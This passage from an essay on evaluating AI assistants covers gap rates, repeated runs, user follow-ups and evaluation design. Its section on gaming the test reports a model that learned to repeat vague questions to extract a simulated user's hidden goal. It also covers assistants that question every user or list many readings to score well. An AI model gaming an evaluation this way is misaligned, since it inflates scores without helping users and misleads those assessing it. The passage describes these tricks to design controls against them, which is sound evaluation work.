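The rival is better whenever more than about 15 percent of requests have a gap. Two testers could agree on every conversation and still recommend different assistants if they assumed different values of *g*. Guessing *g* is risky because estimates for library users run from about a fifth to well over half, depending on what the researchers counted. Interviews with 200 randomly chosen users would measure a *g* of 0.3 to within about 6 points, and an error of that size would change the first assistant's overall score by less than 3 points. That assumes the people who agree to an interview are typical. People with embarrassing needs may be more likely both to decline and to have hidden the need in the first place.

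The tester should also calculate *r* separately for each kind of gap. If two-thirds of the gaps are vague requests and one-third are wrong guesses, an assistant that reaches the need in 70 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second has an average *r* of 0.5, as in the example. A tester who created every gap by deleting words would measure an *r* of 0.7, put overall success at 0.82 instead of 0.77, and miss that the assistant nearly always fails the person with the rental form.

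In a related formula for AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by crediting each run in which an agent asked a question with the agent's average success on the complete version of the task. This assumes that any question reveals everything the user needs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) suggests that this assumption is too generous. When its researchers hid details that users had stated, asking whenever something was missing recovered only 12 percent of the loss. A single request at the right moment recovered 41 percent, or 25 percent in the cases that remained after an audit.

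### More scenarios or more runs

Models vary their answers, so it is tempting to run each scenario many times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps by giving 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. About 80 percent of the problems came out the same way all five times. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance of the score is

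(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*,

where *B* is the variance between problems and *W* the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only *W*/*R*. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 percent.

Suppose a tester can run 600 conversations with a gap, the assistant succeeds in 47.5 percent of them, and about three-quarters of the variance lies between scenarios, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' median model. Running 600 scenarios once each gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, while running 120 scenarios five times each gives about 8. Conversations probably vary more from run to run than code does, which would make repetition somewhat more useful. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern on a general knowledge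 test, where asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first.

Repeated runs are more worthwhile when scenarios are expensive. If the interview and writing cost $60 per scenario and each judged conversation costs $2, Zhou and colleagues' cost formula gives about three runs per scenario. Two or three runs also show how consistent the assistant is, which a single run cannot.

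The scenarios have to come from different people with different needs because near-copies add little information, as with Hernon and McClure's 15 questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 math problems from a larger pool. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Ten versions of the rental form would similarly give little more information than one.

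### Asking users again

Nobody acts on the answers in a staged scenario, so for the last step the tester goes back to the people from the interviews. A week or two later, the tester asks what they did with the assistant's answer and whether it worked. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following users beyond the session because doing so can help distinguish momentary relief from lasting benefit. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) cautions that usage logs cannot show whether an answer worked.

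The tester should also ask whether the goal has changed. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that discovering a more important goal may be a good outcome even if fewer people complete what they set out to do. For example, the renter may have learned from the assistant that the form commits her to another year and decided not to sign it.

Users will miss some failures even after acting on an answer. In *Is That Clear?*, each participant received one sound answer and two with a planted mistake. A tester could also plant mistakes in answers given to volunteers who have nothing at stake, to estimate the share of failures people notice. If volunteers notice 60 percent, and 15 percent of real users later report a failure, the true failure rate is about 25 percent, assuming no false alarms. That implies a success rate of about 75 percent, close to the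 0.77 from the formula. If the two figures were far apart, the scenarios or the proxies would probably be unrealistic.

### How an assistant could game the test

An assistant trained to do well on such a test may learn behavior that raises its score without helping anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The researchers rewarded a model for asking questions that made a simulated user's hidden goal easier to predict. The simulated user treated "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of the goal, so the model learned to repeat vague questions like that one. The researchers then trained the model with a stricter simulated user, which answered such questions with "No, that's all". After this, the model asked about 1.3 questions per task, compared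 with 4.2 before training, and the agent it assisted completed slightly more tasks.

*InfoPO* (2026) checks for the same trick by separating generic openers from questions about a specific missing item, such as an order number. Applied strictly, this rule would count "What are you working on?" as a generic opener, even though it would reveal the rental form at once. It is also the kind of neutral question that Dervin and Dewdney recommended to librarians. The proxy should therefore answer any question about purpose truthfully, and reply to "Anything else?" as the interviewed users do when asked.

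The controls catch an assistant that asks every user a clarifying question. *CLEAT* (2026) reports how often an assistant asks about vague requests separately from how often it makes the right choice about whether to ask. It finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how often they choose correctly. To catch irrelevant questions, *ReqElicitGym* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each probing question targets a requirement that is still hidden. An assistant might also list a dozen readings of a request to make sure one fits, so the tester should give no credit for more than two or three.

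The tester can publish a few example scenarios and keep the rest private, so that assistants are less likely to have seen them in training. The tester can also write new scenarios from fresh interviews for each round. Even private scenarios pass through the company's servers when the test runs, so the tester should not use the same ones for long.

A company can also raise the score without changing the assistant. If it defines a gap narrowly, or samples mostly simple factual requests, it might report a *g* of 0.1 and an overall success of 0.86 for the assistant that scored 0.77. Someone outside the company should draw the sample and classify the interviews. They should also publish *g* and the separate scores so that others can recalculate overall success with their own figures.
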